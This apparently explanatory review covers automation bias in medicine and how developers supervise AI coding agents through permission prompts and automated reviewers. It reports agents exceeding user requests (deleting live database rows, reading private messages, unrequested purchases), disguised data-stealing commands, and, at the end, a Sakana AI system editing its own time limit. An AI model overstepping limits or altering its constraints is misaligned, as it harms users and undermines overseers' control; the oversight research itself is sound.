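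Inattention can't explain all of the missed errors. Careful reading is enough to catch a misspelt drug name, but recognising ketoacidosis from a parent's message takes clinical judgement. Every doctor received drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the emergency without AI. The doctors also knew that no real patient would suffer. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and errors that common should be easier to catch than rare ones.

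Clinicians in live pilots look much more sceptical. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one pilot in which clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts and another in which they used 20%. In a third pilot, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports low use and a "near-universal need for clinician edits".

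These figures don't show that the clinicians caught the errors. Some ignored drafts because they disliked the tone or found them irrelevant, neither of which requires judging whether a draft is safe. Ignoring drafts still protects patients. In a study that Hu and her co-authors reviewed, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of its drafts risked severe harm or death. At that rate, 70 of 1,000 drafts would be dangerous. If doctors chose a fifth of the drafts without regard to safety, they would choose 14 dangerous ones. If they then missed the danger in two thirds of those, about nine would reach patients. Leaving drafts unused would have stopped 56 dangerous replies, and checking would have stopped only five. Newer models may write fewer dangerous drafts, but if doctors also use more of the drafts, patients' safety will depend more on the checking.

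Checking drafts carefully also uses up much of the time they save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, a gain that reviewing and editing might cancel out. In one of the pilots Hu's team reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which also found that drafts could add editing work. Doctors who hope to save a lot of time therefore have a reason to skip some of the reading.

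### Notes written by AI

Software can also listen to a consultation and write the visit note for the doctor to sign. The doctor can check the note against her memory of the consultation, but less reliably if she signs all her notes at the end of the day.

A fall in editing over months of use would be hard to interpret. Suppose a doctor corrects 20 words in a typical note in her first month and five in her sixth. She may have stopped reading closely, but the software may also have improved, or she may have learned to state her findings aloud so that it records them. She may also have stopped fixing clumsy wording. Comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits would help by showing how many errors the software made and how many she left in. If both the software's errors and her corrections fell by three quarters, she would be catching the same share as before.

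### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each X-ray came with a rating said to be from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reports the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

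| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The experiment compares correct advice with wrong advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap reflects help from correct suggestions. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a real screening system would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

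Radiologists might have followed a respected colleague just as readily. Sánchez describes another experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about as much with either label.

A newer study used a commercial AI system and its real mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same ones with AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to flag. The median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it.

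The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers that the AI missed, they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, down about 6% from 0.47. They apparently still looked, but were less willing to recall the woman for further tests when the AI had marked nothing.

Their responses to the AI's false alarms support this explanation. When reading the images of 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers were correct 21% of the time alone and 39% of the time with the AI. With the AI, they therefore recalled fewer women in both groups, including some whom it had flagged. They seem to have raised their criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before recalling a woman. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried AI suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six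 of the ten readers marked something suspicious alone, but only two did so after seeing the scores. Low scores like these may reassure a reader, even though the AI displays them as warnings.

All the readers worked without AI first, so some of the change could have come from seeing the images a second time. The researchers also chose a set in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. The size of the effect in ordinary screening is therefore uncertain.

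In another, more encouraging reading study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI and took about as long as without it, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But radiologists don't always dismiss false alarms as readily as Taib's readers did. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. The false findings made the radiologists more likely to suspect an aneurysm, and inexperienced readers also recommended more intensive follow-up.

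### Overruling an AI that is right

Clinicians can also reject good advice. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, additional readers decide, a step called arbitration. At some centres, arbitrators also review cases where both readers want to recall the woman. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past screenings of 45,602 women in London and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. They asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. Records for the 39 months after screening showed which women had cancer.

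The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged for cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 caused symptoms before the next screening about three years later, which found the remaining 52.

Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together flagged 65% of the women with cancer, compared with 56% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 49% and 48%, so most of the AI's advantage was lost. But arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. Only about 8% of the women flagged by the AI or the first reader had cancer, so the arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical.

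The AI's marks also gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so it was right about the woman for the wrong reason. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. Those 24 are the clearest cases of under-reliance, though some of the tumours may have been barely visible at the time.

In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) argue for research into how to build experts' trust in the AI and make its results easier to explain. Both work at Google, which has an interest in doctors trusting its system. If arbitrators only trusted the AI more, they would accept more of its false alarms as well as more of the cancers it found. Better explanations would help more if they let arbitrators tell the 24 well-marked cancers from the thousands of false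 alarms.

Readers in a live trial also dismissed most of what an AI flagged. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI flagged 1,345 women for an extra look. Readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. They reviewed about 90% of the flagged cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram, which takes 59 seconds on average. The paper interprets this speed as a sign that senior readers could judge the AI critically and override it quickly. The speed could also mean that readers had stopped taking the flags seriously. But they dismissed over half of the cases after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used, so at least some of the speed came from better information.

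In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasoning behind such decisions. They gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the predictions didn't. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments.

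The mistake about independence matters because a radiologist and an AI often rely on the same features of an image. Suppose half of all patients with a certain complaint have pneumonia, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 70%. The AI's estimate is also 70%. If the two estimates were independent, the combined odds would be (7/3) × (7/3), or about 5.4 to 1, which is a chance of about 84%. If both are based on the same shadow, the chance is still close to 70%. A radiologist can therefore trust the AI too little in general and still become overconfident when its estimate matches hers.

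Neither error is a lapse of attention, so telling radiologists to concentrate wouldn't correct either one. Agarwal and colleagues concluded in the 2023 version of the paper that hospitals should usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Collins drew a similar conclusion from the recruiter experiment.

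Doctors who use chatbots for diagnosis have both missed out on correct answers and been misled by wrong ones. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 must have failed to get good answers from it or failed to accept them. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases reasoned less accurately than the others.

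Sánchez suggests that the results depend on how easily a clinician can check the AI's output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this idea. It also doesn't apply to the cancers in the Taib experiment, because the AI didn't mark them and readers had no mark to check.

### Large screening programmes

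The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two readers or to screening with AI support. The AI sent about 90% of mammograms to one reader instead of two. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the readers' workload fell by 44%. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports similar gains in Germany, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000, and in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2.

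These results don't show that readers catch the AI's mistakes, because a team can improve even while its readers catch fewer of the cancers the AI misses. For example, suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI flags 85 of them. Readers working alone would find 74 of the cancers, including 11 of the 15 that the AI misses. With the AI, they find 75 of the 85 it flags but only six of the other 15. Their total rises from 74 to 81, but it would have been 86 if they had still found 11 of the 15 unflagged cancers.

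MASAI partly tests whether readers became worse at finding cancers that the AI missed. If they had become much worse, and nothing else had compensated, more cancers should have caused symptoms between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Chance could explain the difference, and the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Readers may still have overlooked some cancers that the AI missed, but any such losses were probably smaller than the gains elsewhere, or not much larger.

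Clinicians can't easily see how well a system works. American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for years before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw only a few alerts at a time, too few to estimate an error rate.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

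In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and in 40.4% when they didn't.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and others compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI, before and after the centres started using it for some colonoscopies. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before, and in 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

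The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The patients could have differed between the two periods, particularly because doctors were using AI for only some patients by the second period. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could not adjust for all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment published in February 2026, urges caution about what the result means for colonoscopy practice.

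A later Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI again |
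|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on, but there was almost no lasting gain once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The group's later detection rate of 36.3% overstates the gain because the three doctors who had found polyps least often did 44% of the examinations in the first period and only 12% in the last. Six doctors got worse between those periods, five improved and two stayed about the same.

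The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. Most importantly, the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether in the last period, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen's team suggests that a loss of skill may appear while doctors use AI and fade after they stop.

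Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Lost skill or lost attention?

A doctor may miss a flat polyp when the AI is off because they have become worse at recognising flat polyps, or because they can still recognise them but have got used to waiting for the AI to mark them. The detection rate falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the Polish figures which happened.

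If the Polish decline was real and temporary, lost attention explains it better than lost skill. Experienced doctors probably don't lose a skill built over a thousand or more procedures within three months and then regain it soon after the AI is gone, but a habit of waiting for the AI's mark could come and go that quickly. This is still a guess, because the Norwegian trial didn't observe a decline followed by a recovery.

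Pedersen's team cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. The doctors may have been searching less, or the marks may have let them search more efficiently.

A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them examine randomly chosen patients without it. It would also ask them to find polyps in short recorded clips, after telling them that some of the clips contained one. Doctors who had lost skill should do worse than those who had worked without AI on both the patients and the clips. Doctors who had lost only attention should do worse on the patients but just as well on the clips, where they know they must search.

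Eye tracking during the clips could show whether a doctor looked at a polyp and failed to recognise it, or never looked at it. But never looking could also be a loss of skill, because experienced doctors learn where polyps tend to hide. The researchers could also remind half of the doctors that they were working without AI. A reminder might restore attention within a single procedure, but it couldn't teach anyone to recognise a flat polyp.

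## Do people read what they approve when an AI agent asks permission?

Unlike radiologists, who open a mammogram to look at it, developers are usually busy with something else when an approval prompt interrupts them, and they can answer it with a single click.

### What an approval prompt shows

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The developer can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask about such commands again. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what it can reach. It asks before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. Users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, according to OpenAI's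 *Running Codex safely*.

Most permission prompts give the developer little information for judging the agent's request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that prompts in commercial products mostly show the raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes contain more information, but products rarely use them when the agent wants to run a command.

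A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on auto-approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a developer who read it carefully might not have known what they were approving.

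How often prompts appear depends on the product and its settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, a paper by OpenAI staff (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions, or about one in 14, would have triggered a permission request. For Claude Code, Anthropic describes dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which removed much of the benefit of using an agent.

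Nearly all of these requests are harmless. When OpenAI gave the 720 requests to an automated reviewer, the reviewer allowed 713. If the reviewer was right, about one request in 100 should be refused. A developer who answers 50 requests a day would then see a questionable one about every other day, and a disastrous one much less often.

### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex. They may, but careful supervisors would also approve nearly everything if bad requests were rare.

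The 93% mentioned earlier comes from an older article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rise doesn't show that users became less careful either. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands by August, and the people who still answered prompts may have differed from those who answered them earlier.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything they're shown. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole approach in ordinary language, and it comes up once per task instead of every few minutes.

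But rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command, which mostly just delays the work. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user then tells Claude what to change, so many of the rejections are probably requests for a revision.

Developers also seem to watch more for an agent going about the task wrongly than for dangerous commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. About 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can tell from a plan whether the agent has misunderstood the task, but often can't from a single command.

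### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic planted errors to measure whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's. The reviewer is an AI model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

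| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the automated reviewer blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Together they would have stopped it in 943 cases (89.6%), so the testers added about half a percentage point.

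The testers did worse on the commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Presumably some commands had fewer obvious warning signs, which made them harder for both people and software to catch. A plan that relies on a person to catch what an automated check misses should allow for this overlap.

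Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. It also resembles the third cause of the vigilance decrement that Klein and Feltmate describe, in which observers report fewer signals as they learn how rare they are.

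Some of the decline may instead reflect differences between testers. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear. If sessions had a fixed length, the testers who got past 50 prompts would have included more of the people who clicked quickly from the start.

Fatigue during the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If everyone had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17%, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Shorter sessions would not have helped much. Some testers may have already picked up the habit of clicking through in their everyday work.

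### Could the testers recognise a dangerous command?

A browser game in which players supervise a coding agent, approving or refusing its commands against the clock, offers a rough comparison. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's author reported on more than 40,000 plays. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 12% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer.

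People who know they are looking for dangerous commands can recognise the plain cases about 88% of the time. If Anthropic's testers had the same ability and refused whatever they recognised, a refusal rate of 13.6% would mean they properly read only about 15% of prompts. The players probably knew more than average about coding agents, since many came from a programmers' forum, but lack of skill is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 88% and 13.6%.

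Unlike ordinary work, the game warned players about threats, and about 34% of its commands were threats. Both differences make threats easier to detect. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester faced a single dangerous command, some after answering more than 50 prompts.

Players' caution led them to refuse safe commands. About 45% refused a command that deletes old build files, a routine step before rebuilding a program. Some 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

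Skill and information mattered more when the danger was hidden. Players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", a command that starts a script stored elsewhere in the project. They could see in the agent's log, just above the prompt, that the script would send data to an outside server, but about 65% approved the command. Players missed such disguised scripts 53% of the time, compared with 28% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

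### How far to trust Anthropic's result

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default for most subscribers, so it had an interest in justifying that product. It has not published the commands or said how many different ones it used. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity.

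A developer who approves a destructive command at work may lose a week of code, but the testers had nothing of their own in the test environment. A tester who approved such a command wasn't necessarily inattentive. They may have read it, realised that it could only damage a practice project and approved it to get on with the task. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than they would be working alone.

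Their expertise is also uncertain, because Anthropic's text calls them professional testers while a chart caption calls them developers. Willison (2026), an independent developer, quotes that caption in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the reviewer protects against hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

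The comparison probably also makes the reviewer look better than it is, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real ones are often ambiguous. In Anthropic's earlier article, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic said there that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found that it missed some actions that went too far.

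Even allowing for these objections, a 13.6% refusal rate does not look like good supervision. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. If real stakes had tripled the refusal rate, testers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands. The exact rate for developers at work remains unknown, as does how much individuals differ. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result is consistent with everyone catching about one in seven or with a careful seventh of people catching them all.

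### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated reviewer.

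The stakes were real here, but users chose whether to approve actions by hand. Those who did may have chosen to because their tasks were riskier, and riskier tasks would probably lead to more harm no matter who did the checking. The grading was also done by an AI model, which may have misjudged what some users wanted.

The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. About six of the manual sessions and seven of the automated ones would then contain serious harm, so the automated sessions would be slightly worse overall, even though a much smaller percentage of the flagged ones contained serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

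Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers and found that their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after AI agents arrived. The agents probably did not cause this change, because the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects where no agents were active. Without that comparison, the change could easily be mistaken for complacency brought on by the agents.

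### A simulated day with an assistant

People refused far more often in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant attempted 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond anything the user had asked for.

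Yan compared three arrangements. In one, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, 44 people decided only on the ten actions an AI model had not already cleared, including all seven unrequested ones. The other 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and opening private information. They then answered a prompt whenever their rules called for one.

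| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about every action | Approved by people who had set rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
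| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 unrequested ones (40.3%). The share falls to 32% without the harmless call to the airport. They also approved about 94% of the actions the tasks required, so they weren't refusing at random. Their sensitivity was about 1.8, roughly that of the ordinary supervisor at the start of the day in the earlier example. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt.

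Approving an unrequested action isn't always a lapse, since someone might be glad of travel insurance they hadn't thought to ask for. Yan therefore distinguishes what the task authorised from what the person wanted, and the 40.3% is based only on what the task authorised.

### Why did Yan's participants refuse so much more often?

They refused about 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that seven of the 18 prompts were for unrequested actions, so participants soon had reason to expect more. Players of the browser game also met many threats and caught most of them, which is consistent with this explanation.

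Eight questions that Yan's participants answered before the simulated day began probably also gave them an unintended warning. The questions asked what an assistant should do on its own, and five described an assistant doing something nobody had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an optional pass. Minutes later, the assistant tried to do exactly those things.

The prompts were also easier to understand because they described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. Judging a shell command takes some expertise, unlike judging a request to buy a $25 lounge pass. The participants' only job was supervising, whereas the testers also had coding to do. In the 1993 flight simulations, people caught a machine's failures very efficiently when they had no other task.

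Fatigue can explain little of the difference. Yan's participants had little time to tire, answering at most 18 prompts in about 11 minutes, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell how much each contributed to the gap. A cleaner test would give the same people the same kinds of prompts and change only the share of bad ones.

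Yan's comparison also suggests that fewer prompts may not make people more careful. People who set rules answered about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still left most decisions to them.

That approval rate is high partly because people who firmly objected to an assistant opening their private data could choose "never" and so received no prompt to refuse. But even with these automatic blocks included, the people with rules stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, or choosing "ask" may have inclined them to consider each request on its merits. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. People in all three groups felt about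 equally in control.

Some participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases, people with rules received a prompt about an unrequested action they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases. No money was at stake and no real messages were exposed, so participants may have guarded their privacy less than they would at home.

### What developers say about their own habits

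Salerno's team interviewed 18 practitioners and then collected 115 survey responses. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The same share said they skim requests, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so it may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

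These answers are hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 13.6%, even allowing for the fact that the two come from different people. Respondents may have overstated their care, but many may also have meant that they read selectively. About 77% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining special privileges, and 64% when it is unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and someone who does it could honestly say they pay close attention to permissions.

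A developer who reads selectively, however, has to notice at a glance that a command deletes something before deciding to read it closely. About a quarter of the respondents focus on the command or the title of the request, and about a third check which file it names. Neither habit would reveal what "npm run analyze" does. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected.

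Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about specific types of action instead of attention in general, and 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was lowest, but still 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and highest, at 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. This suggests that developers review requests less closely when they see less risk.

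Developers who reviewed agents' code carefully were not much more careful when approving agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards doesn't replace reading the permission prompt, because a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code.

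Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu's team controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported skipping close review more often than other developers for most types of action they approved.

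Developers who approve requests without reading them may have more incidents of their own to report, or they may work in places where everyone is in a hurry and things go wrong more often. Either explanation is more likely than hearing about accidents making people careless. These associations need confirmation, because the survey was taken at a single point in time and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicate, too fast or otherwise suspect. One of Salerno's interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, but also described reading and approving every request by hand as exhausting.

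## What do supervisors do once they stop approving each step?

Developers who tire of approval prompts can turn them off. They can still watch the agent and interrupt it, or check its work afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users make this change as they gain experience.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

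Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have shifted their attention from a stream of harmless commands to the few moments that need it.

But experienced users may interrupt more because their agents go wrong more often. Suppose a new user's agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and the user stops half of those. An experienced user sets harder tasks, so the agent goes wrong in 30% of turns, and the user stops 30% of those. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns, even though the experienced user catches a smaller share of the problems. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that harder tasks could explain part of the rise it observed.

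Users also interrupt for many reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval on and 1% with it off to produce both averages. Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval all along.

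Fewer interventions wouldn't prove that supervisors had become inattentive, because a better agent needs less correcting. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how often the agent went wrong and what share of those errors users stopped in time. They could randomly assign users to work with or without auto-approval, then plant errors in both groups' sessions. If experienced users on auto-approval caught as many errors as people who approved each step, Anthropic's reading would be right. Measuring the delay before each interruption would also help, because someone who is watching should react within seconds, while someone busy elsewhere might take many minutes.

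### Shortcuts

Interviews suggest that experienced users watch less closely than this. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched agents live, and a user can notice an unusually long run without paying much attention to what the agent is doing. However, the interviews were in the summer of 2025, and these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so live watching may not have been worth the effort.

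When they reviewed the results, they relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as proof of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the outcome and said, "I don't care what it does in between." The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that users do consider plans, but an agent may not follow even a good plan after it is approved.

Agents can also break rules while pursuing a reasonable goal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A supervisor who read only the plan and the final result could easily have missed this.

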